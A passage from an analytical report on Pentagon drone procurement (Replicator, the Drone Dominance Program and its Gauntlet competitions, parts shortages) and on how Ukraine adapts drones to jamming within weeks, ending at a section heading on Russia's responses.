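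Three months later, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 1, 2027. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon still needs legislation for the command. In its own defence bill, a Senate committee had already proposed a four-star command for robot warfare (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Each change gives drones a more senior advocate, but new managers have to hire staff and learn the job before they can buy anything faster.

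DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, of which $53.6 billion (98%) depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Jules Hurst, the official acting as comptroller, said reconciliation money allowed more flexibility over when to spend it and suited fast-changing technology. That flexibility would help with some of the problems Replicator had faced, but Congress might not pass the bill.

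Senate appropriators were already discouraging hopes of a reconciliation bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the bill the department would have to consider giving up some traditional weapons to buy drones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

In mid-October, Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the earlier budget briefing suggests that they are largely the same money. The request included $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion for defences against them.

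### Judging Replicator from outside

Hicks and Sherman consider Replicator a success in the ways that mattered most to them. They say it was on track when they left office in January 2025, and that it made later, larger drone programmes easier to start. They also cite Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific and who said of Replicator in December 2025, "It's alive," adding that his forces were exercising with it. But Hicks and Sherman are judging their own project, and they admit they don't know whether the Pentagon met the August 2025 goal.

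Bill Greenwalt, a former congressional staff member who helped write many acquisition laws, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the acquisition system could not meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances, and then only outside the normal budget rules. He was too pessimistic about the first deliveries, which were made within those rules, but the shortfall in numbers supports his view. William Hartung, of the Quincy Institute think tank, called the delays "totally predictable" and said it was more important to test new technology properly before buying it in bulk.

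Hegseth's Pentagon told The Washington Times that Replicator was one of many cases in which the department "would go around the existing system". Hicks and Sherman insist that they worked within it. They seem to be right legally, but Hicks received written updates every week and could call in almost anyone who was holding up a purchase. The Pentagon has thousands of programmes, and a deputy secretary can't give many of them that much attention.

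The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress has enough information to judge Replicator a success or a failure, since some members have had trouble getting details. The service doesn't make that judgment itself. It also asks whether the drones can fly far enough for the Pacific and cope with the weather there.

Hicks kept the details secret because she expected China to try to steal the designs and plan against them. Within days of the announcement, Chinese state television broadcast a programme on Replicator that included a hologram of Hicks. The Pentagon also took months to decide what it could publish, partly because DIU had no authority to classify information and another office had to write the rules.

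The Pentagon has published neither an exact target for Replicator nor an exact count of drones delivered, so outsiders can't compare the two. They also can't work out what each drone cost or how many passed realistic tests. Publishing the total delivered by August 2025, without saying which models or where they went, would give China very little help in defeating them. It would also let Congress check the program's central promise before voting on a request more than 50 times Replicator's original budget.

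## The Drone Dominance Program and the shortage of parts

The Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's next attempt to buy cheap drones in large numbers, was funded from the start and picked its first winners less than three months after asking for proposals. Those companies then fell behind on deliveries, probably because they couldn't get enough motors, batteries and electronics that met US limits on Chinese parts.

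Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the Drone Dominance Program in a memorandum on July 10, 2025. He wanted every squad to have small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Its $1.1 billion budget came from the July 2025 reconciliation law, so the programme avoided the long wait for an ordinary appropriation.

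### Four rounds of buying

Officials asked companies for information in November 2025, published a formal request in December and chose 25 companies from hundreds of submissions in January. Travis Metz, who led the programme, said this pace seemed "insanely slow" to entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards, as Zoldi recounts in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

The programme consists of four competitions, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. Military operators fly the drones, officials rank them, and the best companies receive orders. The Pentagon intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, according to West and Metz's testimony to a Senate committee, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). The orders are supposed to grow as the price and the number of winners fall.

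| Gauntlet | Date | Planned order | Price per drone | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | February–March 2026 | 30,000 | Up to $5,000 | 11 |
| II | August 2026 | About 60,000 | Up to $5,500 (long-range) or $4,500 (short-range) | 9 |
| III | Spring 2027 (expected) | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| IV | Autumn 2027 (expected) | Up to 150,000 | About $3,000 (target) | About 3–5 (planned) |

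The $3,000 target comes from the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* gives an earlier target of $2,000 for the last round. The programme can meet its goal without reaching either price, since $1.1 billion divided by 200,000 drones is $5,500 each. Lower prices would matter more if the Pentagon later wanted millions of drones.

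### The first Gauntlet

Soldiers, marines and special operations troops flew about 800 sorties over two weeks at Fort Benning, Georgia. They had only two hours of training on each drone, so one that needed an expert pilot was likely to score badly.

In the long-range mission, they had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once. Pine trees weakened the radio links, which the organisers hadn't planned but found useful. The urban missions covered shorter distances, and some required flying one room deep into a building. Company pilots could earn extra points in an optional test with live warheads.

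The final score combined the mission results, the operators' opinions and each company's ability to manufacture. Evaluators recorded accuracy, setup time and how long it took to find the target. After each mission the operators answered questions, including "Would you take this drone to battle?"

Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, came first with 99.3 points. Neros, a Californian start-up, scored 87.5, and the lowest of the 11 winners scored about 70. Skycutter's drone used an optical fibre, so the trees didn't weaken its control link. The organisers didn't test resistance to jamming in this round. Only 24% of the drones reached 10 kilometres.

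Officials wrote on the programme's website that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). They wanted to buy whatever performed best in these missions instead of writing a detailed requirement first.

### Why the Pentagon publishes the ranking

A company's rank determines the size of its order. In the first round, the winner could sell up to 2,500 drones and the eleventh-placed company 1,500. Early delivery could earn a larger order, while late delivery could mean a lower price or cancellation. The public leaderboard shows results for each type of mission, so a company can see where its rivals did better. It then has about six months to catch up. Companies that lose or never entered can enter later rounds.

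Performance Drone Works didn't place in the first Gauntlet. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, the company said that watching soldiers use its drone had taught it to simplify the controls and guide the operator through each step from launch to impact. It then failed to qualify for the second Gauntlet.

Experience seemed to help. Fifteen of the 19 companies that qualified for the second round had some connection to the first, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. AeroVironment, which makes the much more expensive Switchblade, entered for the first time and didn't qualify. Two of the first round's winners also failed to qualify.

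### Late deliveries

The first winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within 2.5 months and the rest within 4.5. If those periods began when the results came out on March 6, 2026, half were due around May 20 and all around July 20. In June, Neros had shipped its entire order of 2,400, but the other companies had shipped only 560 between them. The combined total was about 15% of the drones then on order.

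By August 25, the companies had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60%, according to an analysis of the programme's public tracker in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Only three of the 11 companies had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones. These totals overstate what troops could use, because the tracker still listed every drone from Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter and ModalAI as pending inspection.

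The tracker's total is well below the 30,000 drones that officials had announced. In June, Metz was still saying "We have ordered 30,000", when the tracker showed 20,000 from ten companies. The eleventh contract, which passed from the third-placed company, Napatree, to the related Perennial Autonomy, seems to account for the remaining 2,320 in the tracker's total. The announced figure matches the planned budget, since $150 million buys 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. But it never fitted the order sizes well, because eleven orders falling evenly from 2,500 to 1,500 add up to about 22,000. Including a bonus order for 2,000 that Neros received in August would bring the total to roughly 24,300.

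The dates show production becoming the longest stage:

- The Pentagon took 160 days to get from Hegseth's memorandum to the formal request for proposals.
- It took another 79 days to choose the winners.
- After a further 172 days, 40% of the drones had still not arrived.

This was still much more than the "hundreds" Replicator had delivered after 22 months, though these drones are far cheaper and simpler. Replicator's first deliveries came slightly sooner, nine months after its announcement, compared with 11 months from Hegseth's memorandum to the first accepted drones.

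### The missing parts

Roblin thinks the likely cause of the delays was an industry-wide shortage of legally acceptable sensors, motors, batteries, chips, navigation equipment and speed controllers, the circuits that regulate the motors. A typical small attack drone has four motors, so the first order needed almost 90,000. The second needs about 240,000, and an order for 150,000 drones would need 600,000.

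China dominates the supply of these parts. It makes about 92% of the world's neodymium magnets, which go into the motors, and more than 75% of drone flight controllers, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year with cheap Chinese parts. American factories make far fewer, and customers may wait up to six months for motors and batteries, Aeronaut reports. A company that waited six months for motors would have missed the 4.5-month deadline even if it had ordered them the day it won.

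Pentagon officials West and Metz warned senators in February that the first order might strain parts makers. They wanted large, predictable orders to persuade those companies to expand. Neros had an advantage because it had already specialised in mass production and was supplying similar drones to the Army.

The shortage probably doesn't explain every delay. Perennial hadn't delivered any drones for the first order by late August, but the handover from Napatree may have held it up. Officials also still allowed Chinese motors and batteries in the first round, though some companies may have stopped using them early to avoid changing their designs a few months later.

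### The limits on Chinese parts

The National Defense Authorization Act already restricts Chinese parts in military drones. From the second Gauntlet on, the programme also excludes Chinese motors and batteries. Companies that relied on them had about five months to find other suppliers, as DroneXL's *Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) pointed out in March.

Officials added a Supply Chain Framework in April 2026 that schedules tighter rules in 13 areas, from propellers to navigation receivers. A company may have to show where a circuit board was made as well as who sold it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*.

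Metz made the main security argument, that the United States must be able to get parts in a war without depending on an opponent's export policy. China has already restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in peacetime, so the concern is realistic, especially if the drones are meant for a war with China. The US Commerce Department also found cybersecurity risks in some foreign drone technology, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs*.

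A manufacturer that replaces a Chinese motor has to find another supplier and then get the whole drone approved again, which can take a long time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Rebuilding the Supply Chain*. The new motor may draw more current or weigh more, so the manufacturer may have to replace other parts too.

Other federal policies also make foreign parts harder to get or more expensive. The Federal Communications Commission, which must authorise radio equipment before companies can sell it, has restricted new foreign drones and parts since December 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The FCC’s New Role at the Center of the U.S. Drone Market* (2026). In August 2026, President Trump imposed a 100% tariff on some drones and critical parts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Bolsters National Security and Strengthens U.S. Supply Chains* (2026). A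 25% tariff on further parts begins in February 2027, though companies with certain federal approvals get a 180-day delay. These tariffs give American factories a reason to expand but raise costs for drone makers that still need imports.

The Army opened its own motor production line at a depot in Pennsylvania on June 30, 2026. Two of the first motors went into a drone for a competition, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA). The line is a start, but the next order will require hundreds of thousands of motors.

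Dropping the limits would probably speed up deliveries now, at the risk of losing the supply when the Pentagon needs it most. The Pentagon might do better to order common motors and batteries before each competition ends, since every winner will need them. Some MRAP manufacturers bought their steel early in much the same way. Some of the motors might not fit the winning designs, but that would be a small loss compared with months of delay.

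### The second Gauntlet

The next round began in June with a qualifying event for 49 companies. The 19 that passed had five weeks to build 120 drones of each competing type, which tested their factories before the August final at Fort Carson, Colorado.

The final had separate missions for long-range strikes and for fighting inside buildings and other confined spaces. Operators received four days of training this time and flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. All 11 types in the long-range tests reached 15 kilometres, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). That is a large improvement on the first round, but better designs may not explain all of it. The qualifying event had removed the weakest entrants, the operators had more practice, and companies could enter a drone built for distance.

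It is less clear how well the drones coped with jamming. Metz had said the Pentagon's counter-drone task force would jam radio links and satellite navigation throughout the missions, but the officials' summary that Harper quoted gives sorties and distances without mentioning jamming. Perennial, which won the long-range competition, said its drones had proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions" (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). This suggests some jamming took place, but we can't tell from a winner's press release how strong it was or how many drones it stopped.

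The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from this round's winners, including 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. That is nearly three times the first order, which was still incomplete three weeks before the new results came out. The companies now also have to do without Chinese motors and batteries.

Officials also added a round for bomber drones. They announced it in July and scheduled the tests for October, with 17 companies taking part (Mukhina, 2026, *Seventeen makers head to Michigan to test bomber drones for the Pentagon*).

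### Whether an adversary changed any design

The redesign of Skycutter's winning drone is the best documented in the programme. SkyFall was already making the drone in Ukraine, at 123,000 a month by Skycutter's account, and the two companies redesigned it to remove the Chinese parts, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). They made this change in response to American rules. The drone's optical fibre protects it from jamming, but drone makers in the war had adopted fibre before the programme began.

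Neros comes closer, because its winning drone in the second Gauntlet can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, even if jamming cuts the radio link on the way. But jamming is a general threat that manufacturers had known about for years. The organisers had also announced it months before the test, which a real adversary wouldn't do.

There is no public example of an adversary defeating one of the programme's drones, the manufacturer then changing it, and troops receiving the new version. The programme's delivery dates therefore measure how fast the Pentagon can buy a drone, not the Pentagon's fielding time (D) against a new threat.

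The six-month schedule allows a rough estimate. Suppose new jamming appears at a random point between two Gauntlets, and companies have a countermeasure ready for the next one. The average wait is three months, and half the order should arrive 2.5 months later, so D is about 167 days. If the adversary needs 60 days to get around the new design, the protected share is about 26%, and late deliveries would lower it.

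The programme could do better by changing drones between competitions. West and Metz said winning companies would work with frontline test units and improve their drones in weekly or monthly cycles. The Pentagon could check whether they can by changing the jamming without warning during a test and recording how many days each company needs to get its drones working again.

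## How Ukraine changes its drones within weeks

Ukrainian units and manufacturers regularly change a drone when the enemy has found a way to stop it. The Drone Dominance Program has yet to show it can do this. Small changes can take days or weeks, but getting a new kind of drone into use all along the front has taken more than a year, even in Ukraine.

### From a lost signal to a modified drone

Most of the changes are responses to jamming. The pilot of a radio-controlled FPV drone sends commands on one frequency and receives video on another. A jammer transmits a stronger signal on those frequencies, and the drone crashes or, if it can, flies home, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains.

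In late 2022, one Ukrainian unit near Donetsk flew ordinary Chinese-made Mavic drones with little interference, and one of them lasted six months. The unit moved to Huliaipole in January 2023 and lost the use of three Mavics within two weeks, according to an officer's account in Euromaidan Press. After the unit moved again, towards Bakhmut, its crews adapted by working from pickup trucks with Starlink satellite internet. They chose launch positions by signal strength and reacted quickly when jamming began.

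If that isn't enough, the unit has to work out what went wrong. A Ukrainian drone trainer told C4ISRNET (2025) that when a pilot loses control of a drone, instructors look at the frequency, altitude and route. They collect these records over time to find patterns, and tell other pilots which frequencies still work.

Engineers can then alter the drone. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a Ukrainian strike unit's workshop in January 2026, where the unit's own technicians assemble and test drones before adding the explosives. They write their own firmware, the software that runs a drone's electronics, and work directly with private developers. Depending on the problem, they might change a setting, rewrite the firmware or fit a different radio.

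Manufacturers also make changes on request. Vyriy, for example, added a "cruise control" mode that keeps a drone flying if it briefly loses its link to the pilot, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine’s Vyriy Adds “Cruise Control” to FPV Drones to Outsmart Russian Jamming*.

Ukraine often tests changes to its drones at the front. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) visited a drone battalion with a group dedicated to research and development, whose members test new equipment in front-line positions. If a change works, the unit can order more of the new version, and other units can find it in an online catalogue.

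Units that defend against Russian drones go through similar steps. After the 13th Khartiia Brigade was hit by a drone it couldn't jam, its electronic warfare team examined the drone's chip and found that it supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 megahertz. A firmware update could move Russian drones anywhere in that range, even if they were using only 700 or 900 megahertz at the time. The brigade therefore shortens fielding time (D) by ordering jammers for the other frequencies in advance, though it can't get everything it needs at once.

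Ukraine has good reason not to publish the date each frequency stopped working, so outsiders have to use separate cases to work out how long the whole process takes.

### Who pays and who decides

Until about 2024, Ukrainian units mostly received whatever their superiors allocated. They now get drones in several ways.

| Route | Who chooses the drone | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Central orders | The General Staff | The state |
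| DOT-Chain Defence marketplace | The combat unit | The state, from money set aside for the unit |
| Brave1 Market | The combat unit | The state, in exchange for points the unit has earned |
| Volunteer groups | Volunteers and the units they help | Mostly donors |

Through DOT-Chain Defence, a unit picks a product, and the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contract, pays the manufacturer and oversees delivery. The system opened in July 2025 with 12 units and a few dozen models of FPV drone. By August 2026 it had 486 units, and they could order without paper requests, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026). Mukhina (2026) reported in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* that by November the catalogue had 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment.

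Each brigade gets an allocation every month, so the money is usually there when a need appears. This removes the wait for funding, which can last 26 months at the Pentagon.

Brave1 is a government agency that connects drone makers with the armed forces, investors and universities. It gives grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (roughly $11,000 to $180,000) for promising technology, its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*. The grants are tiny compared with what Ukraine spends on finished drones, but a cheaper or more effective design can be worth many times the grant that funded it.

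Brave1 also runs the online market where units spend points awarded for confirmed strikes and other combat results. Since the spring of 2026, units have used points to buy about 5 billion hryvnias (somewhat over $100 million) of equipment a month. The National Guard's 1.7 million points were worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), or about $115 a point. The market was also due to let units specify a drone's radio link, camera and payload when ordering, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*.

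Points direct money to crews who use it well, but a unit that loses most of its drones to new jamming will earn fewer points just when it most needs a different drone. A government pilot project called Basic Level may help, since it guarantees a minimum monthly supply to units holding a sector of the front.

Most drones still arrive through central orders, although foreign accounts tend to emphasise the marketplaces. The previous defence minister planned to buy 70% of FPV drones through the DOT-Chain Defence marketplace in 2026. Arsen Zhumadilov, the procurement agency's director, said in LB.ua's *Marketplace or tender?* (2026) that the new ministry team had dropped that target. By November 2026, 16 months after it opened, the marketplace had delivered one in five of the drones the agency bought, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026).

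Central purchasing has changed too. Since March 2026, the General Staff has chosen drones from a ranking based on combat data and marketplace orders, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*. Zhumadilov said the ranking tends to favour established manufacturers, so the ministry planned tenders that would let smaller ones compete on price. By October it was moving purchases to tenders in which the lowest price is the main criterion, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026). This should save money, but each tender needs a specification before it begins. If the jamming changes in the meantime, Ukraine could face the Pentagon's problem of fixing requirements too early.

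Getting a new product into the marketplace is fairly simple. The manufacturer has to be Ukrainian, solvent and free of sanctions. Applications are handled in order, but a request from a military unit moves a company up the queue. Brave1 has also helped to change more than 50 government resolutions and six laws, partly to introduce new equipment faster.

Volunteers often fix the official system's mistakes. Thousands of centrally bought drones have sat in warehouses because Russia learned to jam their frequencies before anyone flew them. TechRadar describes a volunteer workshop that refits up to 2,000 of them a month.

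### Changing frequencies

The simplest way to escape a jammer is to move to a frequency it doesn't cover. Ukrainska Pravda quoted the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov as saying that in one area of the front in 2025, 20% of Russian drones flew between 400 and 490 megahertz, 30% between 720 and 1,020, and the rest between 2,100 and 2,300. A jammer built only for the middle band would miss 70% of them. Ukrainian drones have spread across frequencies in much the same way.

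A drone can also change frequency in flight. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in a shared sequence. Ukrainian engineers adapted civilian hobby software into a control system called MILELRS, which warns the pilot of jamming and can switch channels automatically. Schwennesen's team found it had resisted Russian jamming remarkably well.

The video link is harder to protect. Most front-line FPV drones use analogue video, which takes up a wide band and needs a fairly powerful transmitter, so Russian operators can easily find and jam it. The drone may still obey commands, but its pilot can't see where it's going. Ukrainian units have responded by moving video to unusual frequencies above 7 gigahertz and by using relay stations.

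Digital video resists jamming better, but it costs more and delays the picture. Schwennesen writes that the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide whether an attack succeeds. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 30 centimetres in 20 milliseconds and 1.7 metres in 100, a difference that could easily make it miss a hatch or a doorway.

### Fibre-optic control

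Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming and can fly into basements and tunnels, where a radio signal would fade. The timing of their adoption is better documented than that of many other changes in the war.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A Ukrainian company builds its first fibre-optic drone, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 |
| March 7, 2024 | Beskrestnov documents Russian FPV drones flying on fibre |
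| Mid-March 2024 | Ukrainians copy the idea |
| Mid-2024 | Russia shows how effective the drones are around Kursk and Pokrovsk |
| August 2025 | Several Ukrainian brigades have them, but Ukraine is still catching up |
| March 2026 | More than 25 Ukrainian teams are working on the technology, and factories can make thousands of drones a month |
| April 2026 | A world shortage of fibre has doubled the drones' price |

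Molloy reports that Ukraine made its copy within a week. Ukrainian engineers already knew of the idea, but the cable had been too expensive. At $1,000 for 500 metres, a 10-kilometre cable would have cost $20,000, about 50 times as much as a cheap FPV drone. Chinese factories then expanded production for both sides, and the price of a spool fell from $2,500 to around $500 in two years, according to DroneXL (2026).

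Making a copy in one week is therefore weak evidence of how soon most crews could use one. Seventeen months later, DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) still described Ukraine as "racing to catch up". D is longer than 17 months, because the threat to Ukrainian crews was Russian jamming, which some had faced since at least January 2023.

Fibre defeated jamming but brought other problems. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and turns less easily. The cable can snag or break. In the woods around Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to protect it, and Ukrainian soldiers shot some of the drones down with shotguns. In early 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, though some drones have since flown much further.

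Khomenko reported that an engineer in one Ukrainian unit built a drone with both fibre and radio control after repeated signal losses. If the cable breaks, the pilot can continue by radio unless a jammer is covering that frequency.

Fibre supply is also a weak point. A global shortage in 2026 raised cable prices five- to sevenfold, according to StateWatch. The procurement agency had to let manufacturers adjust the prices in existing contracts so that deliveries could continue.

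### Automatic guidance

Another approach is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot selects a target on the video screen, and software on the drone then keeps the target in view and steers towards it. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn give the example of the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance system that can keep steering the drone when jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

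This works well against the small jammers that protect trenches and vehicles, many of which have a range of only 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 18 seconds, so the software only has to guide it without the pilot for a short time. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the software.

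But the pilot still needs a usable picture to choose the target. Directional jammers can reach several kilometres and may cut off the picture before the pilot has chosen. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which the drone loses its signal several times, then locks on to a target after about a minute. One video can't show how often the drones succeed, and successes are more likely to be published than failures.

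### Interceptor drones

Jamming does little to stop drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or that navigate by themselves, and missiles that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars are a poor way to destroy cheap drones. Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones to hit them in the air.

Molloy writes that when an instructor proposed using FPV drones to bring down other drones around 2023, soldiers thought it was impossible. A Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone this way in February 2024. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and by early 2026 its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day. Two years after the first success, interceptors had become a major part of Ukraine's air defence.

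Ukraine's commander-in-chief said interceptors destroyed more than 70% of the Shahed long-range attack drones over the Kyiv region in February 2026. According to CEPA, about 6,300 interceptor flights brought down more than 1,500 drones in one month, or roughly one for every four flights. If each flight used up a $3,000 interceptor, bringing down one drone cost about $13,000. That is well below the $35,000 that Molloy gives as the price of an attacking drone, although some of the 1,500 were probably cheaper models.

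Besides speed and a good pilot, an interceptor drone needs a radar crew to guide it to the target, especially at night or in fog. A model that can catch a Shahed may be unable to hit a slow reconnaissance drone. Russia has also made its Geran version of the Shahed faster and better at evading interceptors.

Changing how crews operate can take months, as Ukraine's work on remote control shows. Pilots used to sit near their antennas, where Russian drones could find them. Brave1 made remote control a priority around mid-2025. The first confirmed remote interception came in March 2026, and by July Hrytseniuk was calling the method standard for interceptors.

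### How long a change takes

Samuel Bendett's estimate of two weeks to three months is near the middle of the published range. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the cycle usually takes a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Molloy reports that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks and that FPV drones change faster. In *Innovation Under Fire*, Phachulia (2026) describes a cycle of weeks or even days.

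None of these estimates includes a list of dated changes that others could check. They may also measure different things. One of Molloy's interviewees said the technology changes every week, which could be true along the front as a whole even if each manufacturer makes changes much less often. If 300 manufacturers each change one product every 90 days, an average of more than three changes reach the front each day.

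The times are easier to compare by type of change.

| Type of change | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or software | Moving to a frequency the radio already supports | Almost immediate |
| Product already in stock | Marketplace delivery | 8 days on average |
| Product made to order | Marketplace delivery | About 45 days |
| Major redesign | Long-range strike drones | 4–6 weeks |
| New part across much of the fleet | Thermal cameras, late 2025 | About 2 months |
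| New way of operating | Remote control of interceptors | About a year |
| New type of drone at scale | Fibre-optic drones and interceptors | 17 months to 2 years or more |

"Weeks" is therefore a fair description for software changes, new parts and many redesigns, but not for new types of drone in large numbers. The marketplace figures cover only part of D because they are measured from when a unit places its order, after someone has identified the problem and found a product that solves it.

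Keeping useful parts in stock can matter as much as designing them quickly. Suppose Russian forces need 90 days to find a way to jam a new radio, which is Patt's estimate, and Ukrainian engineers then need two weeks to find a replacement that works. If the replacement is in stock, the crew goes 22 days without a working link and has one 80% of the time. If a factory has to make it, the gap is 59 days and the crew has a working link only 60% of the time.

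### What the speed costs

A stock of parts can go out of date, as the drones in Ukraine's warehouses did, and so can jammers. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, of the Ukrainian manufacturer Piranha Tech, told Ukrainska Pravda that outdated jammers were flooding the market because nobody had clearly specified what was needed and where.

Hundreds of manufacturers also produce a lot of equipment that doesn't work together. One brigade in Molloy's study uses 14 kinds of interceptor. Soldiers get used to one manufacturer's controls and service and are reluctant to switch even when a rival charges less, so the market is less competitive than one would expect from a catalogue of 1,800 items. Zhumadilov hopes that more interchangeable drones will make switching easier, as the European Union's rule on chargers did for phones.

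Soldiers also need time to learn each new model. Khrapchynskyi said they often received jammers without basic training, and some had put the antennas in metal boxes or under nets that blocked the signal. Others jammed their own side's drones. He thought people could learn to use the equipment in six days, but the military had no way to train enough of them.

Ukraine has reduced its use of Chinese parts, but it's hard to say by how much. Horowitz and colleagues write that nearly all its drones relied on them in the first year of the war and that the share had fallen to around 38% by 2025. Molloy, however, describes an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors. Both could be right if a motor assembled in Ukraine counts as Ukrainian even when its magnets are Chinese. In that case, China could still stop production by withholding the magnets.

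The most serious drawback may be that good ideas spread slowly. An electronic warfare officer in the Khartiia Brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that few units kept detailed records of their equipment, and that commanders had given no clear instructions for reporting it. So one brigade may solve a problem while the brigade next to it keeps losing drones. In the example above, a unit that hears about the made-to-order radio 30 days late has a D of 89 days, and its protected share drops from 60% to 50%.

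A Ukrainian military electronic warfare centre now sets common rules for sharing data between devices, and manufacturers are moving towards standard designs. Standardisation should help good ideas spread, but it could also make it easier for Russia to defeat many drones with one jammer.

### Whether other countries could copy it

Other countries are trying to copy parts of the system. Britain, Sweden, Denmark and Norway have studied DOT-Chain Defence, and NATO, France and the United States have announced similar marketplaces, according to InternetUA. In April 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency signed a cooperation agreement with agencies from five partner countries. Zhumadilov said the partners wanted to know how to urgently buy something that hadn't been on the market before.

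CEPA's David Axe doubts that Western countries can match Ukraine's speed without fighting a major war, because their soldiers aren't learning from daily attacks and their companies don't face the destruction of their country if they fail. Western countries will also always be somewhat behind if they copy what works in Ukraine. A Philadelphia Inquirer columnist heard from every front-line drone unit she visited that American drones sent for testing earlier in the war had performed badly because of Russian jamming or short range.

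Michael Newton of CEPA also objects that Ukraine's system, which grew out of donations and scattered workshops, lacks the common standards that a multinational alliance needs. A British unit may have to share data and ammunition with a Polish one, so NATO can't let every brigade choose equipment entirely for itself.

Exercises can replace some of the experience of war. At a 2025 NATO exercise called Hedgehog, a small team of Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy and caused havoc among British and Estonian forces, Schwennesen writes. One of Molloy's interviewees suggested that Australia buy the drones an opponent might use and give them to the enemy team in its own exercises. This would expose weaknesses without anyone being killed, though an exercise opponent is unlikely to be as inventive as an army fighting to survive.

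Ukraine's tolerance of failure is harder for a peacetime force to copy. A Ukrainian crew may try an unproven drone because it would otherwise have none, and losing a $400 drone hardly matters. A peacetime force has less reason to accept a crash that injures a soldier or a civilian, but it could still drop some of its rules. Molloy recommends that Australia stop holding small, cheap drones to the same safety regulations as crewed aircraft.

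War also provides the demand that keeps the factories busy. Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (more than $7 billion) in the first half of 2026. A country at peace will buy far fewer drones, and those it stores may become obsolete. Zhumadilov said stockpiles were no longer enough and that his agency hoped to learn from its partners how to keep an industry developing between wars.

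The unit budget is probably the easiest part to adopt. An agency could run the catalogue and sign the contracts, while units spent a monthly allowance on drones, radios and jammers. Zhumadilov wouldn't extend this to products such as artillery shells, because users have little reason to care which factory made them. In the United States, Congress would have to let the money cover both purchases and modifications, and units would need permission to fly what they bought.

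The points system would be much harder to use in peacetime, because there are no real strikes to reward. An army could give points for results in exercises, but crews would then learn what scores well in exercises, even if it wouldn't work in combat.

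## How Russia answers, and how long each change takes

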